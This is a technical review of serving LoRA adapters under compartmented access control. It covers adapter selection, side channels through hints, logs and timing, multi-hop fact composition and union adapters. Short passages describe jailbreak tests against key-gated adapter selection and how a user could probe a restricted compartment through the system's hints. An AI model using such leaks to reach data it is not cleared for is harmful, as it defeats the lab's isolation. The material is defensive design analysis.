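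On ten language tasks with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, SEQR achieved 93.5 per cent of the correct adapters' scores, while averaging all ten adapters achieved 67.5 per cent. An older method called Arrow, which compares the input with the single direction to which each adapter responds most strongly, achieved 90.9 per cent. Arrow agreed with SEQR, which picks the adapter with the strongest response, on only 16 per cent of word fragments, compared with 10 per cent for random guessing. Arrow still scored within three points of SEQR, which suggests that the exact choice matters little on these tasks. It would matter more for a query that depends on a fact only one adapter contains.

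Fleshman and Van Durme came closer to testing facts in *LoRA-Augmented Generation (LAG) for Knowledge-Intensive Language Tasks* (2025). They trained 1,000 adapters, each on one Wikipedia article, and a second set for tasks such as fact checking. For each word fragment and layer, LAG uses Arrow to shortlist 20 adapters, then loads the one with the strongest response. If the library includes task adapters, LAG separately chooses one of those to use as well. The selector needs no training or training data, so a lab could run it on just the adapters in a clearance set, although the team did not test access control.

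With adapters chosen by LAG, a 3-billion-parameter model achieved 92.1 per cent of its score with the correct adapters, compared with 59.5 per cent when it used no adapters. Most of the improvement seems to come from the task adapters. Loading only an article's adapter, chosen by a keyword search of the articles, gave 62.6 per cent, and adding task adapters chosen by LAG raised this to 92.2 per cent.

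The question-answering results are more relevant to the researcher, but much weaker. On Natural Questions, the model answered 27.0 per cent of questions correctly without adapters, 30.9 with LAG and 38.8 with the correct adapters, so LAG achieved about a third of the gain from the correct adapters. On TriviaQA, the correct adapters gave no gain, and LAG lowered the score from 50.8 to 46.5. Because LAG chooses an adapter for each word fragment, one answer can draw on several adapters without adding their outputs together, but the method has so far done poorly on factual questions.

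### Choosing by key

Shaaban and Elmahallawy remove relevance from the choice altogether. In their system, each request begins with a secret key that the model treats as a single word fragment. A small network reads the model's internal state at that position and selects one adapter. (They call the system LOCKET, the same name as the unrelated refusal method of He, Duddu and Asokan.)

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so nothing later in the prompt can affect the state at the key's position. A jailbreak therefore cannot change which adapter loads. The team confirmed this with 3,922 prompts, including jailbreaks, damaged keys and genuine keys placed later in the text. They also put each of the 128,259 fragments from the model's vocabulary in the key's position, and only the real key unlocked the private adapter.

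In a test with three private data sets on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, every key selected the intended adapter. An attacker with the right key could pick a person's hidden name from a list of candidates 29 to 41 per cent of the time, compared with at most 12 per cent with a wrong key or no key.

Each request gets exactly one adapter, so the researcher, who would hold a Data key and a Training key, would have to know in advance which compartment contained the answer. A third key for a union adapter would remove this limit, but only for that combination.

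The system also doesn't fully isolate the private data. Requests without a valid key go to a fallback adapter, which the team trained on all three private data sets after masking personal details, so answers to people with no clearance still depend on private data. In a related test with one data set, a membership inference attack on a fallback adapter trained on masked text had an AUC of 0.63. Training with differential privacy, which adds noise to limit the influence of any one record, reduced it to 0.50, no better than guessing. For strict compartments, the fallback should be the base model alone. A lab that already has a login system could also replace the key-reading network with a table of users and adapters.

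### What the selector can leak

Every selector is built from something, and a lab can undo its isolation by building one from restricted files.

| Selector | What it is built from | Safe arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| AdapterSwap | Sample texts from every compartment, fitted together | Fit a separate selector for each clearance set |
| AC-LoRA | Embeddings of every compartment's documents | Search only the permitted documents |
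| SEQR | Adapter weights, plus two numbers per layer from each adapter's training data | Load these only for permitted adapters |
| LAG | Adapter weights | Shortlist only permitted adapters |
| Key-gated selection | Keys and artificial prompts | Keep the keys secret |

AdapterSwap shows how information can leak even when the filtering is correct. Its discriminant analysis finds directions that separate all 21 groups, so each group's samples affect the directions used for the others. In the lab, adding new Architecture files could switch one of the researcher's queries from the Data adapter to the Training adapter, even though the server would never load the Architecture adapter. The researcher would learn very little from this, at most one bit per query. Someone with a copy of the selector could learn more by checking which texts fall inside the Architecture cluster.

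*SEQR* rules out training a selector across compartments for this reason. Dropping the labels would make AdapterSwap's choices worse. On Llama-2, a version that shortened the embeddings without using the labels chose correctly 53 per cent of the time, compared with 81 per cent with the labels. Fitting a small selector for each clearance set is a better solution, since Fleshman and colleagues say refitting takes little computation. The researcher's selector would need only Data and Training samples.

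A feature of Huawei's system that is meant to help users causes a more serious leak. If the most relevant adapter is one the user may not access, the system hints that the most relevant information may be out of reach. In a company where everyone knows which departments exist, this helps people decide when to ask a colleague. Under need-to-know, the researcher could use it to search a restricted compartment by asking about one unannounced model design after another and noting which questions trigger the hint. The hint depends on restricted documents, so it violates the definition of isolation even if every word of the answer comes from permitted adapters.

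The lab could keep the convenience by publishing a short description of each compartment it is willing to acknowledge, then comparing queries with those descriptions. The hint would then reveal only published information. The lab would write no description for a compartment whose existence is secret, and a question about that compartment's subject should get the same answer as if the compartment didn't exist.

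Records of the selector's choices can also leak information. *When Routing Reveals Membership* (2026) studied mixture-of-experts models, which send each word fragment to a few of their many internal sub-networks. Knowing which sub-networks a text activated made it easier to tell whether the text was in the fine-tuning data. This held even when the part that chooses the sub-networks was unchanged, because fine-tuning had altered the internal states that determine its choices. Nobody appears to have tested this on adapter selection, but SEQR and LAG also use internal states to choose adapters for each word fragment. The main risk comes from engineers who can see the server's logs but lack the researcher's clearances, so the lab should restrict detailed logs to people who hold every clearance in the user's set.

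Timing can reveal a compartment's activity even when the logs are secure. The AC-LoRA code can load adapters on demand, which saves memory but slows answers. If several users shared such a server, a burst of Architecture queries could push the Data adapter out of memory and delay the answer to the researcher's next Data question. Keeping all the adapters in memory would remove that delay. Otherwise, the lab could reserve separate memory for each clearance set.

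## Questions that need knowledge from two compartments

A server that loads one adapter per query cannot answer a question that needs two. Suppose the Data files record that the lab removed all short pages from corpus C7, and the Training files record that training method M fails on corpora without short pages. The researcher asks whether M will fail on C7.

Loading both adapters makes both facts available, but the model still has to connect them. Retention doesn't measure this, because it counts questions about one compartment at a time. A merge could have a retention of 1.0 for Data and for Training and still fail every question that needs both, so the lab needs a separate set of these joint questions. The researcher's question would be a poor test, since a guess is right half the time. A better test would ask about M on C7 and on an unfiltered corpus, and count a pair only if both answers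 are right. The lab should also drop any question whose facts the separate adapters can't recall, because a wrong answer would only show forgetting.

Most experiments use two-hop questions, which require combining two facts. In "Where was Russ's spouse born?", the first hop leads from Russ to his spouse, Hay, and the second from Hay to her birthplace, the town of Showing. Hay is the bridge between the two facts. In the lab's case, the bridge is the lack of short pages.

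### Why adding adapters does not chain their facts

*When Does LoRA Reuse Work?* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) argues that combining adapters usually fails on such questions. An earlier version, *Position* (Chen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025), contains a proof for a simplified single-layer model. In that model, an adapter that changes one fact works like an entry in a lookup table, raising the score of one answer in response to one prompt. For example, one adapter responds to "spouse of Russ" by raising the score of "Hay", and a second responds to "birthplace of Hay" by raising the score of "Showing".

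The prompt "birthplace of the spouse of Russ" partly resembles both of these prompts, so both adapters respond. The sum changes the output by

s1 × (Hay − old spouse) + s2 × (Showing − old birthplace)

Each name stands for the score of that answer, and s1 and s2 measure how closely the new prompt resembles the one each adapter was trained on. The result mixes the scores for Hay and Showing, because no step takes Hay from the first adapter and looks her up in the second.

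Giving the second adapter more weight would rank Showing first, but for the wrong reason. Suppose this adapter also contains the birthplace of Lee, who is married to someone else. Because the prompt names neither Hay nor Lee, the adapter raises the scores of both birthplaces equally, no matter whose spouse the user asks about.

The proof is limited evidence about merging because it covers a model with one layer, while real models have dozens. A one-layer model has no later layer in which to use the result of a first lookup, so a single adapter trained on both facts should fail in the same way.

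Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on who 100 people were married to and another on where those spouses were born, with 46 phrasings of each fact. They then used new phrasings to ask where each person's spouse was born, and told the model to reason step by step. They combined the adapters either by averaging them or by weighting them with Arrow, the selection method that compares an input with each adapter's strongest direction. Neither method got more than 8.8 per cent of the answers right on any of the six models tested, which had 3 to 70 billion parameters.

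According to the formulas in the appendix, both methods combine the factors A and B separately, which adds cross-terms. Interference from these terms cannot be the main reason the models failed to join the facts, though, because a single adapter trained on the pooled facts, with no merging, reached at most 10.9 per cent.

### Two facts in one model

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, found much the same problem without merging. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 invented chains like the one about Russ. For 450 chains, the training data included the two-hop question, answered both directly and with the steps written out. For the other 243, it included only the two separate facts.

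On those 243 chains, the models recalled the separate facts and usually answered the two-hop question correctly when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately. The team tried training each chain's first fact into the lower layers of Llama and the second into higher ones, so that the model could look them up in the right order. They also tried adding a training signal for representing the bridge internally. Neither method helped.

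The team suspects that a model learns Hay in two forms, as the output of the first fact and as the input to the second. The internal form that produces the word "Hay" may be useless for looking up the second fact. Writing the name down solves this, because the model then reads it as ordinary input.

The same models could sometimes combine two facts without writing out their reasoning if both facts had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt, or if one came from pretraining. For example, after learning that an invented person's favourite programming language was Scala, Llama could sometimes answer correctly when asked who created that person's favourite language. Its accuracy averaged about 20 per cent across 17 sets of such facts. The researcher might therefore get direct answers to questions that combine a secret with public knowledge, but not to questions that combine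 two secrets.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the cause clearer in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*. They trained small eight-layer models from scratch on invented facts and some two-hop questions. The models could answer a new two-hop question if its second fact had been the second step of another training question, but failed if that fact had appeared only on its own. When a model learns a lone fact, its lower layers do the lookup and its upper layers turn the result into a word. A two-hop question requires the upper layers to do the second lookup, which they haven't been trained to do.

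Passing the input twice through the same layers solved the problem in those small models, but a lab can't easily rebuild its base model that way. Writing two-step questions from the Training files alone would be easier, and would give the model some practice at using each Training fact as the second step. This has not been tried with separately trained adapters, and Zhang and colleagues' models learned all their facts together.

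Even a rebuilt model might not be enough. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) designed looped models that answered questions that combine two facts almost perfectly when trained only on the answers. When they trained the models to predict every word fragment, as developers train language models, accuracy rose and then fell, although the models still recalled both facts.

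Larger models are better at joining facts they learned in pretraining. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 per cent of two-hop questions and 34 per cent of three-hop questions without writing any steps. Claude Opus 4 answered 31 and 7 per cent. Smaller models struggle even when the facts are in the prompt. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, gave 8-billion-parameter models a few short sentences about birth years and asked a two-hop question with three possible answers. The best scored about 50 per cent, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. None of these tests asked a frontier model to combine two secrets from separate adapters, so a lab should assume for now that its models need to write out the steps.

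### Teaching the steps to every adapter

Balesni and colleagues' models could use written steps, but Chen and colleagues' models failed even when told to write them. This is probably because Balesni and colleagues included worked examples in their training data, while Chen and colleagues trained their spouse and birthplace adapters only on short questions and answers.

Chen and colleagues then added worked examples to both adapters' training data. Each example answered a two-hop question about invented people by stating the first fact, then the second, then the conclusion. The test still used the original set, which paired real celebrities' names with false spouses and real cities. The table shows the range of percentage scores across the six models.

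| Added to the spouse and birthplace adapters | Averaging | Arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.9–7.8 | 1.0–8.8 |
| Worked examples in both | 2.0–14.7 | 73.5–95.1 |
| The same questions in both, without the steps | 1.0–6.9 | 1.0–11.8 |
| Worked examples in the spouse adapter only | 2.0–6.1 | 8.8–12.7 |
| Worked examples in the birthplace adapter only | 2.0–6.9 | 10.8–35.3 |
| Worked examples about a different pair of relations in each | 2.0–7.8 | 43.1–92.2 |

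In the last row, the spouse adapter trained on examples about where people's spouses study, and the birthplace adapter trained on examples about where people's children were born. Neither set of examples included a question about a spouse's birthplace, but Arrow still did well on most models.

The worked examples contain no secrets, so the lab could write one set about an imaginary company and add it to the training of all four adapters without weakening isolation. The lab must then combine the adapters with a method that can change how much weight each one gets as the model writes its answer. Arrow can give more weight to the spouse adapter in the first step and to the birthplace adapter in the second, which probably explains why it succeeded and averaging did not.

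But the high scores may not carry over to a lab's secrets, because they depended on familiar names. When the test used invented people and places and the worked examples used real ones, Arrow scored only 5 to 11 per cent on the three ordinary models and 42 to 65 per cent on the three that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. Internal names such as C7 are more like invented names than celebrities' names, so the lab should use a reasoning model and test it on the lab's own vocabulary.

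It should also know in advance what kinds of joint questions to expect. In another test, the team combined ten adapters, five trained on single relations and five on pairs of them, and asked about a pair that none had covered. The best score was 21.1 per cent, and most were below 5 per cent. The 2026 version adds tests on computer code and on history and geography, and concludes that combining adapters works when their training sets share a solution template.

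### SecureLLM

In *SecureLLM*, Alabdulkareem, Arnold and colleagues (2024) addressed joint questions and access control together. They built three small databases, which they call silos, and trained a Llama-2-7B adapter on each. The model had to translate English questions into SQL, the standard database query language. No adapter had seen another silo's table or column names, so a query that spanned two silos needed both adapters.

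Their best rule combines the adapters at the very end of the calculation:

1. Run the whole model separately with each permitted adapter.
2. For each possible next word fragment, take the highest score that any of the runs gives it.
3. Choose the next fragment from these combined scores, add it to the text, and repeat.

The team measured the errors in a query by counting the changes needed to correct its conditions and dividing by the number of parts in the correct version, so a score of zero means no errors. The table shows averages of the team's results on computer-generated questions, with all three adapters loaded for every combining method.

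| Method | Queries within one silo | Queries across silos |
|---|---|---|
| Highest final score | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Strongest adapter response at each layer | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Summing the adapters' outputs | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Summing the factors | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| One adapter trained on all silos, without cross-silo examples | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| One adapter trained on all silos, with cross-silo examples | 0.0 | 0.0 |

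The highest-score rule made about half as many errors across silos as the adapter trained on the pooled silos, but its queries may still have failed. The pooled adapter had an error score of only 0.6, yet its cross-silo queries returned the right result at most 1.7 per cent of the time. The paper doesn't report how often the combined adapters' queries did so. The adapter trained on cross-silo examples returned the right result at least 98 per cent of the time, but only 21 to 50 per cent of the time when ChatGPT had rephrased the questions.

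Adding the same number to all of one run's scores can change which fragment the rule picks. It shouldn't, because that run's own probabilities depend only on the differences between its scores. Suppose the Data run gives two fragments scores of 5 and 1, and the Training run gives them 1 and 3. The combined scores are 5 and 3, so the first fragment wins. If 10 were added to both Training scores, the combined scores would be 11 and 13, and the second fragment would win. Converting each run's scores to probabilities first would avoid this. The rule also needs much more computation than output combination, since two compartments double the computation for every fragment.

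SQL suits the method well. One of the team's sample questions asks about store managers in Texas and about teachers of certain subjects. Each condition in the query uses column names from one silo, so usually only one adapter gives a confident score at any given point. The researcher's question about M and C7 is different, because neither adapter alone has enough information to favour "yes" over "no". The rule might still work if the model wrote out its reasoning, though the team did not test this. The Data run could supply the sentence about C7's short pages, and the Training run could then continue with what happens to M.

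Later work on permissions has mostly not tested joint questions. Jayaraman and colleagues and *PermDoRA* both tested users with several clearances, but each question concerned only one compartment.

### Why skills combine more easily

Adapters for skills have done better than adapters for facts. Prabhakar, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Soups*, trained one adapter on school mathematics and another on programming, then tested the combination on word problems with awkwardly large numbers. The model had to answer each by writing a short program. Their method, CAT, adds the two updates with separate weights at every layer:

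ΔW = α1 B1A1 + α2 B2A2

It learns the weights α1 and α2 from a small sample of both adapters' training data. With Llama-7B, the results were as follows.

| Model | Problems solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Base model | 5.9 |
| Programming adapter | 8.0 |
| Mathematics adapter | 14.2 |
| One adapter trained on both data sets | 18.8 |
| CAT | 21.1 |

Prabhakar and colleagues argue that the combination solved problems that neither adapter could solve alone. The mathematics adapter gained about 8 points over the base model and the programming adapter about 2, so together they should reach at most 16 per cent. That limit assumes that each adapter still solved everything the base model could. Without that assumption, the two might have solved up to 22 per cent between them, slightly more than CAT did. The comparison with pooled training is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the pooled adapter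 sometimes failed to write a program at all.

Still, the combination clearly helped, probably because both skills can act at once. While the model writes a line of code, one adapter can favour the correct operation and the other the correct syntax, and neither depends on the other's result. But the question about M and C7 has to be answered in steps, because the fact about M is relevant only once the model has worked out what happened to C7.

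CAT did much worse on facts when Chen and colleagues applied it to their spouse and birthplace adapters. After learning its weights from half of the two-hop questions, it answered 21 per cent of the other half correctly, while methods without learned weights answered only 3 to 4 per cent. Learning the weights required joint questions with known answers, and a lab that has those could train on them directly. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) found that merging public adapters with learned weights brought little benefit over training a new adapter on the same data.

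Skills don't always combine either. Chen and colleagues trained one adapter on school mathematics problems and another on versions with an extra condition, then tested both on versions with two extra conditions. A 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics solved 68 per cent of these with no adapter, 34 per cent with the two adapters averaged and 27 per cent with Arrow. Combining the adapters also suppressed a useful behaviour in a smaller model from the same family. It had written 12 per cent of its answers as code, but stopped once the adapters were combined, and the share of answers with calculation errors rose from 29 to 56 per cent.

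A compartment adapter might combine better with a skill adapter than with another compartment adapter. Prabhakar and colleagues merged an adapter trained on a *Dungeons & Dragons* manual with one trained to follow instructions. Merging them with the CAT method produced better answers about the game than most other merging methods did, and better answers than training on both data sets. Searching the manual and giving the model the relevant passages worked even better.

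### Asking each compartment in turn

The lab can also avoid combining adapters and join their answers in text:

1. Load the Training adapter and ask when M fails. It fails on corpora without short pages.
2. Load the Data adapter and ask whether C7 has short pages. It has none.
3. Give both answers to the base model with the original question, and let it write out its reasoning.

Each adapter works alone, so the adapters don't interfere with each other and each keeps its full accuracy. The model reads the bridge as text, which avoids the problem that Balesni and colleagues identified. The last step should be easy for a capable model. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) tested questions whose clues were scattered through a text, and found that using several agents together raised accuracy by up to 46.7 percentage points but didn't help models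 that reasoned poorly on their own.

However, errors accumulate when a question needs two adapters. If each adapter answers correctly 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, both will be right 81 per cent of the time. The Llama adapters of Jayaraman and colleagues answered 55 per cent of SimpleQA training questions correctly, and at that rate both would be right only 30 per cent of the time. Making the adapters more accurate may therefore improve joint answers more than finding a better way to combine the adapters.

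The researcher also has to wait for three answers instead of one. The server can't reuse much of its work on the shared conversation, because the stored keys and values depend on the adapter. The final prompt contains facts from both compartments, so the lab has to protect the prompt and any log of it as material that requires both permissions.

The order of the questions matters too. "Where was Russ's spouse born?" is easy to split because it names both steps. "Will M fail on C7?" is harder because it doesn't mention page length. If the server began with Data, it would have to ask for everything known about C7, and the answer might not mention the missing short pages. Asking about M first shows which property of C7 to ask about. A model may also be able to recall a fact in only one direction. A model that has learned that C7 has no short pages may be unable to say which corpora have none,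 a weakness called the reversal curse.

Some questions are much harder to split. To find the worst pairing among 40 corpora and 25 methods, the server could ask about all 1,000 pairs, or collect 65 descriptions, one for each corpus and method, and compare them. The second approach takes far fewer queries, but it works only if every description includes the property that matters. Diagnosing a failed run is difficult for the same reason. If the run failed because near-duplicate pages had slowly built up over several months, the server would not learn from the Training adapter that it should ask about duplicates, or from the Data adapter that they mattered.

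The parts of a design question have no natural order. The best mix of text for the next run and the best training schedule depend on each other, so the server would have to alternate between the two adapters, revising each answer in light of the other. A union adapter would at least have trained on both sets of files. But pooling the files doesn't put the two facts into the same document, so the lab might also have to write documents that connect them.

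## Training a separate adapter for each clearance combination

A union adapter is trained on the pooled files of all the compartments in a clearance set, so it avoids interference without weakening isolation. Union adapters also gave the best answers in the tests by Jayaraman and colleagues. But a lab might need a great many of them, because each combination of compartments requires its own.

### How fast the number grows

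A group of n compartments can form 2ⁿ − 1 clearance sets, not counting the empty one. Each compartment belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ of these sets, because each of the other compartments can be either in or out. If every compartment holds T tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), training a separate adapter for each set with one pass over that set's text takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ × T tokens in total.

| Compartments | Possible sets | Sets that include a given compartment | Text for single adapters | Text for every set |
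|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 4T | 32T |
| 10 | 1,023 | 512 | 10T | 5,120T |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,288 | 20T | 10,485,760T |

Updates also take a lot of computation. With ten compartments, correcting one memo can force the lab to retrain the 512 adapters trained on its compartment. Those adapters cover 5.5 compartments each on average, so the lab would process 2,816T tokens.

Whether this is practical depends on T. With 10 compartments of 10 million tokens each, one training pass for all 1,023 sets would take 51 billion tokens, which a frontier lab could manage on a small model. With 20 compartments of the same size, one pass for every set would take 105 trillion tokens.

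Union adapters may also need to be larger than single ones. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) describes adapters trained to answer questions about collections of 1 to 99 documents, which needed higher ranks for larger collections. Higher ranks also needed a lower learning rate, and before the team found this, the poor results looked like a limit on how much an adapter could hold. A lab that reuses the settings of its single adapters could therefore underestimate how well a union adapter can perform.

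The lab can at least reuse the material it prepares for training. It can write practice questions for each compartment once and use them for every combination that includes that compartment. It can also reuse documents that connect two compartments, which may help with joint questions. Ten compartments form 45 pairs, and the documents written for {Data, Training} can go into every union adapter that covers both.

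### How many combinations people actually hold

Jayaraman and colleagues acknowledge that the number of possible clearance combinations grows exponentially, but expect far fewer in practice. Each user has only one combination at a time, so the number in use cannot exceed the number of users.

Suppose a lab has 200 staff and ten compartments, each with T tokens of training text, and the staff hold 37 distinct clearance sets that average three compartments each. The lab then needs 37 adapters and 37 × 3T = 111T tokens of training text. This is about 11 times as much text as the single adapters need, but about 2 per cent of what the lab would need to cover every possible set. Each compartment appears in about 11 of the 37 sets, so correcting a memo means retraining about 11 adapters instead of 512.

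AI agents count as users here, and they could weaken the limit. A lab that runs thousands of agents, each cleared only for what its task requires, might need many more clearance combinations than its 200 employees do.

People's clearances also change. If a colleague cleared for Data and Training gains access to Serving, the lab may not have an adapter for all three. The colleague can meanwhile keep using the {Data, Training} adapter and switch to the Serving adapter for questions that need it. This is safe because users may load any adapter trained only on data from compartments they are cleared for.

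### Training fewer of them

The same rule means a lab can train union adapters for just the common clearance sets. Perhaps 12 of the 37 sets cover 170 of the staff. The other 30 people can use the largest union adapter that fits within their clearances, plus single-compartment adapters for their remaining clearances. The lab could also merge adapters for them, using statistics it has already computed for each compartment. But it must never give someone an adapter that covers a compartment they aren't cleared for, even if it is the closest match, because its weights would contain that compartment's secrets.

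If the lab always grants certain compartments together, it can treat them as one for training. Grouping ten compartments into seven lowers the number of possible sets from 1,023 to 127 and leaves fewer single adapters to train and combine. It doesn't reduce the 37 sets already in use, because people who held different sets before grouping still do. If the lab later grants one compartment from a group alone, it has to train separate adapters for the compartments in that group.

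Another option is to train an adapter when someone first needs it. Training can start from an existing adapter for a smaller permitted set. For example, the adapter for {Data, Training} could be trained further on the Serving files to produce one for {Data, Training, Serving}. However, the model may forget earlier material. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, added maths, code, tool use and safety training to a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on these one after another gave an average score of 45.3, compared with 47.8 for training on all four together. They trained whole models, so adapters might forget more or less. Mixing some of the old files into the new training should reduce forgetting, but uses some of the compute saved by starting from an existing adapter.

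Removing a compartment is harder. The lab can't turn the adapter for {Data, Training, Serving} into one for {Data, Training} by further training, because traces of the Serving files might remain. It has to start from an adapter that was never trained on those files.

### Limiting which data may be pooled

*SAFE* (Dukler, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) addresses a similar problem for image classifiers, which is how to delete training images without retraining everything. It divides the images into small collections called shards and trains an adapter for each. An adapter trained on one small shard performs poorly, so some adapters also train on other shards. In the paper's "shard graph", an arrow from shard A to shard B means that A's adapter also trains on B.

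Deleting an image from B then requires retraining every adapter whose shard points to B. If each shard points to d others at random, the amount of data to reprocess grows with d², because each affected adapter uses a different selection of shards. If the lab instead divides the shards into closed groups of d, where every shard points to all the others in its group, the affected adapters all use the same d shards, so the amount grows only with d.

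Dukler and colleagues also apply the graph to access rights. A user may use shard A's adapter only if A has no arrow to a shard forbidden to that user. In a lab, an arrow from Training to Data would not stop anyone from using the Training adapter if everyone cleared for Training were also cleared for Data. Every compartment could likewise have an arrow to material that all staff may read. Any other arrow improves an adapter but prevents some people from using it.

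The table shows average accuracy on seven image collections. A single classifier trained on everything scored 85.0 per cent.

| Number of shards | Isolated random shards | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 81.4 | 82.8 |
| 64 | 68.5 | 79.4 |
| 256 | 63.3 | 77.6 |

Pooling accounts for only part of the improvement, because SAFE also compares each image with the average image representation of each class. Adding this comparison to the isolated shards raised their score from 63.3 to 73.8 with 256 shards. With 64 shards it added less than one point, so pooling accounts for most of the difference there.

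Separation reduced accuracy most on images unlike those used to train the base model. On a dataset of car models, accuracy fell from 75.7 per cent to 62.1 per cent with only eight shards, even with SAFE. This suggests that separating compartments could also reduce accuracy substantially, since their contents are supposed to be absent from the base model.

The team could train new adapters in seconds because its adapters ran on the base model's final output, which the team computed once per image and stored. LoRA adapters sit inside the model and change what later layers receive, so a lab can't reuse stored results this way.

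### Generating adapters from documents

The compute needed for training would matter much less if a program could turn text directly into an adapter. A *hypernetwork*, a neural network that outputs weights for another network, does this.

Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a hypernetwork for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. During training, the base model answers questions with a document in its prompt. The hypernetwork produces an adapter from the same document, and the base model answers again with the adapter but without the text. Training adjusts the hypernetwork to bring the two sets of predictions closer. After that, the hypernetwork needs only one pass to produce an adapter for a new document.

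For documents of up to 32,000 tokens, the generated adapters took about 0.2 seconds to produce. On questions about those documents, they achieved 86 per cent of the score the model got by reading the text. Conventional training on 25 generated questions per document took nearly eight minutes and achieved 75 per cent of that score.

*SHINE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with an 8-billion-parameter model on passages of up to 1,150 tokens. It scores answers from 0 to 100 by word overlap with the correct answer.

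| Method | Preparation time (seconds) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 0 | 23.2 |
| Conventionally trained adapter | 29.3 | 33.0 |
| Generated adapter | 0.3 | 55.6 |
| Passage in the prompt | 0 | 69.4 |

Longer texts were much harder. A version for texts of up to 18,000 tokens scored 14.7 on questions that required several facts, compared with 31.7 when the model could read the text and 11.6 when it had neither the text nor an adapter.

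*Internalizer* (Devine, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) generated adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, far more than the models in most research on compartment adapters. For documents of up to 4,096 tokens, the model predicted 84.9 per cent of the next tokens correctly with an adapter and 63.4 per cent without one. But the test always gave the model the correct preceding words, so the result does not show how well it would answer questions about the document.

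*Code2LoRA* (2026) generates an adapter for an entire code repository, which would suit a compartment that is mostly software. It first condenses the repository into 2,048 numbers, which is probably too few to preserve many exact settings.

When a memo is corrected, the lab could use a hypernetwork to replace that memo's adapter in under a second instead of retraining about 11 union adapters. Everyone would share the hypernetwork, so the lab would have to train it on public text alone.

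The main obstacle is that a compartment with millions of tokens would need hundreds or thousands of generated adapters, and combining them loses information quickly. To reduce this loss, *Latent Merger* combines the hypernetwork's internal summaries of the documents before the hypernetwork turns them into weights. The table gives word-overlap scores on questions about short Wikipedia passages.

| Documents combined | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE |
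|---|---|---|
| One (its own adapter) | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| Two | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| Five | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Ten | 21.0 | 30.2 |

These were the best results for nearly every number of documents in the test. Adding ten finished adapters at full strength scored 0.6 for Doc-to-LoRA and 0.0 for SHINE, probably because generated adapters are so similar to each other. Pairs of SHINE adapters for different passages had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, while conventionally trained adapters were almost perpendicular. The sum of ten adapters that similar is about 9.5 times the size of one, compared with 3.2 times for perpendicular adapters of equal size.

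For now, a generated adapter could cover a few recent memos until the next full training run. Putting the memos in the prompt would probably give better answers, so the main reason to use a generated adapter is that it is faster and uses less memory.

### Modules that work in any combination

A lab could train each module to work with modules it was not trained alongside, instead of training an adapter for every combination. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) does this for organisations that want to contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

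1. The team trains a public model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of web text.
2. Each data owner copies the public model's expert and trains the copy on private data, while the frozen original runs alongside it.
3. The owner also trains a list of numbers that the router compares with each token. A close match sends the token to that owner's expert.
4. To serve a user, the operator loads the permitted experts and their lists.

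Every private expert was trained to work with the same public expert, which helps the private experts work with one another. Removing an expert and its list removes everything that its owner's data changed.

With seven private collections, including code, news and academic papers, FlexOlmo averaged 52.4 on 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model. The team's headline figure is a 41 per cent improvement, but these averages give 24 per cent. In a smaller test with three private collections, FlexOlmo scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data together, using twice the computation, scored 51.5. Removing the news expert made the model worse at writing news but had little effect on other tasks.

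The score of 52.4 depends on an optional step in which each owner finds public documents that resemble its private data, and the team uses all of them to tune the router. A lab should skip this step because it could make the router's treatment of a Data question depend on which public documents resemble the Architecture files. Without the step, the score was 51.3, so isolation would lower the score by only about one point.

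Each private expert adds about 4.3 billion weights, roughly 200 times as many as one of the rank-8 adapters that Pulici and colleagues trained. Each expert also trained on 50 billion tokens, about as many as it would take to train all 1,023 union adapters for one pass over their data in the example with 10 million tokens per compartment. *FlexMoRE* (2026) reduces the size by replacing most of the experts with low-rank ones, which makes the design similar to a collection of compartment adapters with a shared router.

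FlexOlmo's benchmarks mostly measure skills and general knowledge, so they give little idea of how well it would recall a compartment's facts. Shi and colleagues tested verbatim memory by giving models the first 32 tokens of each of 10,000 maths documents. In up to ten attempts, a model trained only on the maths collection reproduced 1.6 per cent of the documents almost word for word, and FlexOlmo reproduced 0.7 per cent. These low rates may reassure a data owner worried about theft, but they don't show whether the model could recall the same facts in other words.

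Morrison and colleagues extended the design to the later stages of training, where models learn to follow instructions and reason. Their combined model scored 49.1, close to the 50.5 they got by repeating the later stages on all the data. Its maths score fell only from 57.9 to 56.2 as they added three more experts. But removing an expert no longer removes every trace of its data, because training changes some layers that all the experts share, and the team averages these changes and then trains the router on examples from every subject. To keep compartments isolated, a lab would have to repeat the averaging and router training for each clearance set. This would take less compute than training 37 union adapters, but the lab would again have to prepare each combination.

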